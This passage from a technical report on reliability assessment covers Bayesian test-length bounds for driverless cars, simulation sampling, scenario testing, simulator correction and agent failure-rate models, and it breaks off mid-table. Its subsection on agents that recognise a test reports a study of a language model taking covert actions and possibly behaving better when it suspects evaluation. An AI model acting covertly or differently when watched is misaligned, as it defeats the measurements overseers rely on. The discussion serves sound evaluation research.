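A Beta prior specifies the probability of every possible pfd, which is far more than an engineer knows. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply CBI to driverless cars so that an assessor has to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. They consider deaths per mile, treating each mile as a demand. If X is the car's unknown probability of a fatality per mile, the assessor states two beliefs:

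Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Here ε is the engineering goal, meaning the safety level the developers tried to reach, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that they reached it. The floor, p_l, is a rate that no car could go below, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. If θ is 90%, one prior might spread the remaining 10% over terrible cars that kill someone every thousand miles, and another might put it all on cars slightly worse than the goal. A short test would expose the terrible cars, but even a long one would reveal little about the slightly worse ones. Of all these priors, CBI uses the one that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that X is below p, the bound the assessor wants to claim.

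The worst prior is easy to find when a car has had no failures in n miles. A car with failure rate x per mile drives n miles without failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so a failure-free test is evidence for lower rates.

1. Among cars that meet the goal, the test favours those exactly at the goal least, so the worst prior puts all of θ at ε.
2. Cars between ε and p would add to the confidence in the bound, so the worst prior gives them no probability.
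3. Among cars that miss the bound, those just above p are the hardest to catch, so the remaining 1 − θ goes there.

The result is a prior with only two points, ε and p. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that X is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and solving for n gives the test length for a required confidence c:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

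For the earlier target, a pfd of 1 in 10,000, an assessor might be 90% confident that the developers achieved a goal of 1 in a million. In the worst case, the odds before the test are then 9 to 1 that the pfd is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 10,000. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test results must raise the odds by a factor of 2.11. About 7,550 failure-free demands are enough, because a controller with a pfd of 1 in a million has a 99% chance of completing that many without failure, while one with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 47% chance. The classical formula requires 30,000 demands for the same claim.

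Zhao and colleagues set the bound for cars at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal a hundred times lower. They consider one version of a car in one unchanging environment, such as a single city. To reach 95% confidence that the car meets the bound, it must drive 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence in the goal is 90%, or 476 million if it is 10%. The table compares these results with those of the other methods, and its figures for the Jeffreys prior and for 50% confidence come from the same formulas.

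| Method | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| Classical formula, as used by RAND | 275 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million |
| CBI, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| CBI, 50% prior confidence in the goal | 273 million |
| CBI, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

CBI reduces the test driving required only if the assessor believes, before any road testing, that the car is more likely than not a hundred times safer than human drivers. The 69 million miles are also weak evidence by themselves, because a car only as safe as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing them without a death. Most of the final 95% confidence therefore comes from the assessor's prior belief.

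The assessor's stated beliefs also limit what testing can show. CBI gives no confidence in any bound below the goal, ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor claimed only that the car might meet the goal, not that it could do better. For bounds between ε and about a third above it, CBI with 90% prior confidence requires more miles than the classical formula.

Less demanding applications need much less testing. For an industrial or agricultural vehicle in a restricted area, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles. If assessors start with 90% confidence that the vehicle meets that goal, the CBI formula requires about 830 failure-free miles to show a rate below one failure in 1,000 miles, compared with about 3,000 for the classical formula.

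A death changes the worst prior because it is strong evidence against cars so safe that they would almost never have a fatal crash, like the single false positive in Salako and Muhammad's example. The worst prior can therefore move the good cars from ε down to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. By their formula, a company that had one fatal crash after 69 million miles would need about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to make the same claim again. The total is about what the Poisson bound requires after ten deaths. In a published example with a stricter bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, CBI requires 3.88 billion miles after one death, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion.

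An assessor also has to find the worst-case prior separately for each question, because the prior that minimises confidence in a bound is different from the one that maximises the expected failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic, even though the assessor may believe that a "worst-case" prior guarantees caution.

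### Justifying the prior confidence

An assessor can use CBI to work out what follows from 90% confidence in the goal, but someone still has to justify the 90%. For a car, that means justifying the belief that it very probably kills fewer than 1.1 people per 10 billion miles before it has driven on public roads. This looks a lot like the problem that Littlewood and Strigini identified, except that the conclusion is now assumed in the prior. In a 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini concedes that such strong claims are "not commonly believable as of now".

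One reply is to base the belief on a part of the car that engineers can check, such as a safety monitor. If the monitor is simple and involves no machine learning, engineers can verify it conventionally. The assessor could then take as a starting probability the fraction of earlier systems passing the same checks that turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. Failure-free simulation could raise that probability. This is the right kind of evidence, but for driverless cars the history is short. Strigini also warns that a monitor is less likely to be perfect in a complex environment, and that its benefit depends on which dangerous situations the driving software gets into.

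Strigini's other reply is that an assessor can ask how likely the fleet is to have no serious accident during its next stretch of operation, rather than demand a rate of 10⁻⁸ for its whole life. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that accidents are extremely rare by design. After any period without an accident, the probability of none during a further period five times as long is at least about 94%, whatever the accident rate of a bad car. This is because a car with a high accident rate would probably have had an accident already, and one with a lower rate would probably go a while longer without one. A company could run one car for a year, then five more car-years, then thirty more, and keep the same confidence as the fleet grows.

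This is closer to how companies expand, and it limits the public's risk at each stage. The result still depends on the prior. If the assessor's initial confidence is 50% instead of 90%, the same calculation gives a guarantee of only about 65%. An observer with no prior knowledge, using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, would put the chance of getting through the next stage at one in six. Strigini accepts that no method gives a strong guarantee for the fleet's whole lifetime, and that a company may still have to take its cars off the road if the initial belief is wrong.

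### One policy and one operational profile

Every formula in this section assumes that the policy and the operational profile stay the same from the first demand in the record to the last demand that the claim covers. The factor (1 − p)ⁿ uses the same p for all n demands. CBI allows for uncertainty about the value of p, but it still assumes a single value. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability changes over time, the assessor has to estimate it at each point of interest, which takes even more testing.

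Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to a second city or a new software version, but the assessor must also state a belief about how the new city or version compares with the old one.

Developers update driving software while they test it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if the car's overall safety depends mostly on a conventional safety monitor that stays the same. They add that a new policy produces different dangerous situations for the monitor to catch, so the monitor's success rate can change even if its code does not.

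If a company discards its old record after every update, it loses most of its evidence. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars drive about 3.65 million miles in two months. If the company released a new version every two months and no deaths occurred, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the current version causes fewer than 82 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 75 times the human rate.

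## Estimating failure probability from simulation and component tests

A simulated controller can fail without hurting anyone, and engineers can run thousands of copies at once. The simplest way to estimate a pfd from simulation is plain Monte Carlo: draw N demands at random from the operational profile, run the controller on each, and divide the number of failures by N. If the true pfd is p, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

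√((1 − p) / (N · p))

To bring that fraction down to ε when p is small, an assessor needs about

N = 1 / (p · ε²)

runs. For a pfd of 1 in a million and an error of 10%, that comes to 100 million runs, of which about 100 would end in failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a commercial truck's driving software at about 47 seconds a run. At that speed, one machine would take 150 years to complete 100 million runs, and renting it would cost about $1.6 million.

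### Importance sampling

Nearly all of those runs would be easy demands that the controller handles correctly. Importance sampling avoids most of them by simulating hard demands more often than they occur in use and then correcting for the exaggeration. Let Q(x) be the probability with which the simulation draws demand x. Multiplying and dividing each term of the pfd formula by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

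pfd = Σ F(x) · P(x) = Σ Q(x) · F(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)]

The right-hand side is the average of F(x) · P(x)/Q(x) over demands drawn from Q. The assessor draws demands from Q, counts each failure with a weight of P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by the number of runs. A failure on a demand that the simulation draws a thousand times more often than it occurs in real use counts as a thousandth of a failure. Assessors can use similar weights to adapt old results when real conditions change.

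Suppose that 1 in 10,000 demands involves a pedestrian against a low sun, and that a driving policy fails on 1 in 100 of these demands and on no others. Its pfd is 1 in a million. If the assessor draws low-sun demands half the time, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have a low sun and about 100 of those end in failure. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is 1 in a million, with a standard error of 10%. Plain simulation needs 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

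The method works this well only if the assessor already knows where the failures are. Suppose the policy also fails whenever a lorry has shed its load across the road, which happens in 4 demands in a million. The true pfd is then 5 in a million. Half the simulation's runs are set in low sun, so only about 2 runs in a million include the lorry, and there is a 96% chance that none of 20,000 runs will include it. In that case, the assessor would report a pfd of 1 in a million, give or take 10%. Nothing in the results would reveal the error, because the standard error is calculated only from the failures that occurred in the simulation.

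In the other 4% of cases the lorry appears, usually once, with a weight of 2. That single failure raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, twenty times the true value. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the simulation produces plenty of failures.

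A more cautious calculation uses the 10,000 ordinary runs, none of which failed. They show, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary demands. This bound is true, but it is 300 times the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error bounds that hold for any finite number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, depends on the largest weight a failure could have, whether or not such a failure occurred. Using it protects an assessor against the unseen lorry but loses much of the saving.

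### Searching for failures in driving software

The ideal Q would draw only failing demands, in proportion to how often they occur. Every run would then fail and have a weight equal to the pfd, so a single run would give the pfd exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the pfd, but a program can try to approximate it in steps.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, did this for complete driving systems, including one that steered from camera images. They simulated about 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway with five other cars, driven by neural networks trained on recordings of human drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Their program used the cross-entropy method. In each round it simulated a batch of runs, selected the most dangerous 1%,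 and shifted the sampling distribution towards the conditions in those runs. Under the final distribution, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

This guided sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation, far below the factor of 5,000 in the low-sun example. O'Kelly and colleagues varied about 500 quantities at once. To keep the weights stable, they had to limit how far the program could shift those quantities.

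The gain in precision was smaller still. For the rarest events, 100,000 guided runs of a policy without a camera gave a probability of 19.8 ± 8.9 in a million, while 100,000 plain runs gave 20 ± 14. But the program had used another 500,000 runs to learn where to sample. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error would have been about 4.6 in a million, judging by the 12.4 ± 3.1 they got from 1.3 million plain runs. The comparison is more favourable to guided sampling for the camera policy, because learning took only 20,000 runs.

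Seven of the study's eight guided estimates are also lower than the best plain estimate for the same event. Chance may explain this, since most of the gaps are within the statistical error and the estimates share runs, but a missed failure region would also make the guided estimates too low.

Warner and colleagues applied this kind of search to a commercial system in 2026. They simulated a car cutting in front of a truck and added random errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. A simple driver model that researchers often test crashed in 40% of plain runs. The truck running its own software did not crash in 2,000 such runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that its crash rate in them is below about 1 in 670.

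They then tried two search methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to cause collisions through errors that are as likely as possible, and it caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, and it caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Five of the nine were failures of the planning software, and in the other four the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid a collision.

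Both methods choose errors that lead to collisions, so neither percentage is a failure probability. Adaptive stress testing had the higher rate, but its collisions followed a single pattern and required errors far less likely than those found by the other method. An importance-sampling estimate would give such collisions almost no weight. Warner and colleagues set out to find and explain failures, not to measure how often they occur. Their error model is based on an upper limit from a specification rather than on measurements of a real sensor.

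Subset simulation estimates the failure probability itself by multiplying larger probabilities. For example, a failure with a probability of 1 in a million might be the last of six increasingly dangerous stages, each reached by 1 in 10 runs from the stage before. With independent runs, about 5,400 per stage, or 32,000 in all, would give a 10% error. In practice, each later stage's runs start from those that reached the stage before, so they are not independent and the error is larger. The method also needs a measure of danger that rises on the way to a failure. If a perception network detects a pedestrian perfectly at one sun angle and not at all at the next, close calls don't help predict the failure. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques and named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

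### Testing by scenario

Developers of driverless cars often organise their tests by type of situation, such as a cut-in or an unprotected left turn, and run a set number of variations of each. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on scenario-based testing, treat these types as strata that divide up the ODD. If Pᵢ is the share of demands that belong to type i, and θᵢ is the probability of failure on a demand of that type, then

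pfd = Σ Pᵢ · θᵢ

Suppose a car meets three types of situation:

| Type | Share of demands | Failure probability | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| Crossing a junction | 9.9% | 10 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| Pedestrian against a low sun | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 12 in a million. A developer who ran equal numbers of each type and reported the overall failure rate would get about 1 in 300, which is about 280 times the pfd.

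Many scenario tests report coverage, the fraction of planned situations tested, instead of the shares. Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. The number of tests can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that didn't affect how the car drove.

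Developers also use tests to find faults and fix them. Zhao and colleagues compare scenario-based testing with mile-based testing, which takes demands as they come, for a car with a single fault that causes all its failures. If the pfd is q and the developer runs t random demands, the fault escapes with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected pfd after testing is

q · (1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario-based testing, let dᵢ be the chance that one test of type i reveals the fault, and tᵢ the number of tests of that type. The expected pfd is then

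q · Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where Π means that the factors for all types are multiplied together. If the fault is equally easy to find in every type of scenario, scenario-based testing is better only when its tests reveal the fault more often than random demands do. If the fault occurs in just one type, the result depends on how common that type is. Suppose there are 100 types, the developer has 10,000 tests, and the fault affects 1% of demands of one type.

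| Share of the faulty type in real driving | Chance that random demands find the fault | Chance that 100 tests of each type find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Scenario-based testing gives a lower expected pfd than random testing when the faulty type is rarer than average, here less than 1% of driving, and a higher one when it is more common. The increase can be larger than the reduction. In the first row, scenario-based testing lowers the expected pfd from 9 to about 4 in a million. In the second row, it leaves an expected pfd of 366 in a million, which random testing would have almost eliminated.

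In the model, a repair removes the fault completely and adds no new one, and the developer divides the tests equally among the types. A developer who knows how common each type is could instead give the common types more tests. Most developers don't know in advance which type is faulty, so they have reason to use both methods.

### Dividing a classifier's inputs into cells

The same sum can be applied to a single learned component, with much smaller strata. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a classifier misclassifies a random input. Its method divides the input space into small cells and has four steps.

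1. They choose cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an observation about image datasets, that pictures of different things differ by at least some minimum distance.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, by placing a smooth bump of probability around every recorded input and adding the bumps up.
3. They draw random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
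4. They multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate and add up the results.

The third step adds information missing from ordinary test data, which include only one version of each image. A network can classify that version correctly and still fail on a slightly altered copy.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on an exercise from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells and estimate an error probability of 0.49%. Weighting the cells equally instead of by frequency would lower the estimate to 0.30%, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where points are common.

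The network's error on test data was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. If the test points came from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity. Dong and colleagues see the gap as a sign that the network is robust to small changes. The gap may also arise because the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly.

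Their published 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% also looks too close to the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives this bound only if the number they list as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.9%.

The method is much harder to apply to images. Dividing the brightness of just ten pixels into 250 steps each would produce about 10²⁴ cells, and each underwater image in the study contains nearly 200,000 numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers with a neural network, estimate frequencies in the compressed space, and test a random selection of small regions around recorded images.

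They applied this version to two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. If it confuses them, it could get too close to the equipment. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, lowered its estimated error probability. The second was a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its network's average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimates showed that the training could do more harm than good. A developer who checked only resistance to small alterations would have missed this.

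The compressed version has a serious gap because it samples only regions around recorded images. A situation missing from the data, like the lorry that shed its load, adds nothing to the estimate. The error calculation also ignores uncertainty about the frequencies and about each region's error rate. The method also assumes that all inputs in a region are equally likely, although real variation, such as a change in lighting, follows its own patterns. Dong and colleagues list most of these limits, and consider the method easier to apply to driverless cars, which have far more recorded data.

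### Checking a simulator against the world

All these methods estimate how often the controller fails in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts: sampling error in the simulated runs, sampling error in the real runs, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the two sampling errors, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

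They propose a fidelity test that checks whether estimates from real and simulated scenarios agree to within a chosen tolerance and level of confidence. In their made-up example, near misses occur in 3.4% of 500 real scenarios and 2.25% of 2,000 simulated ones. The calculated confidence that the rates agree to within 2 percentage points is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, which passes the test with near misses in 2.9% of runs. A final 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

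That narrow interval describes the simulated near-miss rate. The real rate could differ from it by the full 2 points that the test allows, and the 500 real scenarios alone are consistent with anything from about 1.8% to 5%. The test can barely detect differences in the rates of rare failures. If a car crashes in 1 in 10,000 real scenarios and 1 in a million simulated ones, 500 runs of each will probably include no crash, and the two estimates will agree. Zhao and colleagues recognise this, and argue that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and its development. The two estimates can also agree when the simulated and real failures are completely different.

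A simulator that produces realistic images and passes a check on recorded paths may still be wrong about what happens after the car leaves those paths. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three driving policies on recorded scenes and on computer reconstructions of the same scenes. When the policies only predicted a path, their errors were nearly the same on both, which suggests the reconstructions are faithful. When one of the policies steered the simulated car, its errors grew much larger the further ahead it had to plan. Each steering action changes the next image, so small errors can build up.

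### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

Instead of asking whether a simulator is good enough, an assessor can measure its bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms. They run n trials on the real robot, recreate each of them in simulation, and run N further trials in simulation only. If Yᵢ is the real result of a trial and fᵢ the simulated one, the estimate is

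(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ

The second term is the simulator's average result, and the first term corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated results. The statistical method, prediction-powered inference, was developed to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions.

Suppose a robot fails 12 of 100 real trials and 8 of 100 simulated copies of those trials. In 10,000 further simulated trials, it fails 9%. The corrected failure rate is 12% − 8% + 9%, or 13%. Its precision depends on how many of the paired trials fail in both reality and simulation. If six fail in both, six only in reality and two only in simulation, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 from the real trials alone. Reaching the same precision without simulation would take about 33 more real trials.

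Badithela and colleagues found that their method needed 20–25% fewer real trials to get similar bounds on a policy's performance, but gave no benefit when the simulator was too inaccurate. The bounds hold however biased the simulator is, as long as all trials come from the same distribution of tasks and settings.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses control variates, a closely related technique that scales the simulated results before subtracting them. The paper shows that if the correlation between simulated and real results is ρ, even unlimited simulation cannot reduce the variance of the estimate below 1 − ρ² times the variance from the real trials alone. A correlation of 0.5 saves at most a quarter of the real trials, and 0.9 at most 81%. Luo and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene, which raises the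 correlation but uses up some of the paired trials.

These methods are much better for estimating average performance than rare failures. Suppose a car completes 1,000 real trips without a crash, and the simulated copies of those trips have no crashes either. The correction is then zero, and the formula returns the simulator's crash rate. But the 1,000 pairs show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 trips would crash in reality but not in simulation. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million real trips, the same number as without a simulator. Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare extremes is critical for safety but not the focus of their work. *X4Val* (2026) uses a similar approach to predict how a driving policy would perform in Germany after limited testing there. It estimates the average distance between the planned and actual paths, not a crash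 rate.

### Agents that recognise a test

Using paired real trials to correct a simulator's bias assumes that the controller behaves the same way in those trials as it does in use. An AI agent built on a language model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, even when the test runs on real equipment.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The share of test runs with a covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Apollo Research and OpenAI could not rule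 out that this awareness caused part of the drop.

The error could be large. Suppose an agent never acts covertly when it recognises a test, does so in 4% of other runs, and recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.4%. If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in use would be 4%, ten times higher. More test runs would make the 0.4% estimate more precise without correcting the error. Importance sampling could increase the error, because the rare, dangerous situations it favours may look more artificial than everyday tasks and so be easier to recognise as tests.

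## Constant failure rates and independent demands

An assessor who converts a pfd into a mean time to failure, or a failure-free record into a confidence level, assumes that the failure rate is constant and that demands are independent. Both assumptions can be wrong even when the policy and its surroundings stay the same.

### Why an observed failure rate falls

Suppose a company installs one frozen policy in 1,000 robots. Half of them work in quiet warehouses, where a robot fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and half in busy ones, where a robot fails once in 100 hours. Both rates are constant. The company withdraws each robot after its first failure and tracks the failure rate of the rest.

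| Hours of operation | Robots still running | Share of them in busy warehouses | Failures per 1,000 robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 5.05 |
| 100 | 679 | 27% | 2.78 |
| 200 | 558 | 12% | 1.30 |
| 500 | 479 | 0.7% | 0.17 |

The rate falls thirtyfold in 500 hours, although neither type of warehouse has become safer. The robots in busy warehouses failed early and dropped out of the count. Whenever units have different constant rates, the average rate h(t) of those still running changes as

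dh/dt = −(variance of the rates among the units still running)

so it falls until all the remaining units have the same rate.

If a manager treated the failure rate at 500 hours as a property of the policy, they would expect a new robot in a busy warehouse to run for about 5,900 hours on average, but it would average only 100. The group's MTTF of 5,050 hours is also misleading, because half the robots fail within 340 hours. With a constant failure rate and the same MTTF, half would fail within 3,500 hours.

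The effect disappears if the company repairs each robot and returns it to the same warehouse, because the group's failure rate then stays at 5.05 per 1,000 hours. It also disappears if the robots change warehouses every hour, since each then faces the average conditions. Reporting the two types of warehouse separately also removes the effect, but only if the company knows which differences between warehouses matter.

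### The half-life of an AI agent

AI agents that carry out software tasks provide a real dispute over whether a failure rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in METR's way, by how long a person would need. Its probability of completing a task of t minutes is then

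S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon in METR's terms. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which S(t) is 0.8:

t = H · ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 H

Ord's explanation was that a task is a chain of steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant failure rate implies 0.322, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reported 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate implies a factor of 3.1.

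The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's December 2025 figures of 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, but even the lower end gives a predicted 80% horizon of 35 minutes. In March 2026 METR described a correction to its statistical model that had shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would still leave a prediction of 74 minutes. The 27-minute figure is also uncertain, so these comparisons are not a formal test.

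Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

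### Long tasks and late moments

The title of Ord's second article claims more than the data support. METR compares agents' success on short tasks with their success on different, longer tasks, so it does not measure how the chance of failure changes between the first and third hours of a run.

The warehouse arithmetic can produce the Opus 4.5 figures without any such change. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 16 minutes on a quarter of tasks and of 8 hours 14 minutes on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but its 80% horizon is 27 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version for the type of curve METR fits. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks can produce the curve exactly, whether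 the failure rate within each task is constant or rises as the agent works.

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always fails on another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. When Moss (2026) allowed for such differences in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the 80% horizons changed by about a factor of ten.

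Repeated runs of one task can give some information about how the failure rate changes during it. If an agent's failure rate on a task is constant, two 30-minute runs both succeed as often as a single 60-minute run would. This holds for each task, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks. If the rate falls during a task, both short runs succeed less often than the long run does, and if it rises, more often. Ruiqi Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data. In the older release, the five strongest models all succeeded on both short runs more often than a constant or falling rate allows. In the newer release, three of the five models that could be tested the same way did too. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers, none of ten models gave a clear result.

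This is weak evidence that the failure rate rises during a run, because the comparison assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task, which METR's data are not enough to confirm. The same pattern would appear if the rate were constant within each run but longer tasks were harder per minute.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to answering the question because it compared success at different lengths within generated families of similar tasks. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models were almost perfect up to some length, and then their success rate fell sharply. The comparison could not have found a falling failure rate, because its only alternatives were a threshold and a straight line, and the failure rate rises in both.

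The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that reliability engineers care about. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR's horizons describe the difficulty of a task rather than the agent's running time, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so none of these figures is a failure rate per operating hour.

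### Correlated demands and effective sample size

Demands can also influence one another while the average chance of failure stays the same. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists several reasons why software failures cluster. A series of similar inputs can enter a region where the software fails and stay there. One failure can corrupt the program's internal state and cause the next. Conditions can become steadily more stressful, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

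They use a simple model in which each outcome depends only on the one before it. If x is the pfd and r is the chance that another failure directly follows a failure, the correlation between neighbouring outcomes is

ρ = (r − x) / (1 − x)

When r equals x, the outcomes are independent. When r is larger, failures come in runs, with an average length of 1/(1 − r).

The effective sample size is the number of independent demands that would estimate the pfd as precisely as the n correlated ones did. In this model it is approximately

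n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

If failures come in runs of ten on average, r is 0.9, and ρ is also about 0.9 when the pfd is small. A record of 300,000 demands then provides about as much evidence as 15,800 independent demands.

Runs of failures add less uncertainty to a failure-free test than to an estimate of the pfd, because the test depends only on the first failure of a run, while the estimate is also affected by how much the runs vary in length. The chance of completing n demands without failure is about exp(−n(1 − r)x), so the required test grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), here 10. Showing with 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 300,000 demands instead of 30,000.

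To make either correction, the assessor has to know r, and a record without failures contains no information about how failures cluster.

### What doubt about independence does to confidence

Salako and Zhao let the assessor remain unsure whether demands are independent. Their method extends the conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) of the earlier section on operating records. The assessor is again confident to degree θ that the pfd is at most a goal ε, and now also gives a probability φ that outcomes are positively correlated. After n failure-free demands, the lowest confidence that the pfd is below p works out as

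θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)]

provided φ is no larger than 1 − θ and the assessor rules out negative correlation, which hardly affects the result when there are no failures. The last term belongs to the worst case that the assessor's doubt allows: a controller just over the bound whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that it either fails every demand or passes every one. If p is 1 in 10,000, such a controller has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

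The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with 90% prior confidence in a goal of 1 in a million and a bound of 1 in 10,000.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence with no doubt | With 1% doubt | With 5% doubt |
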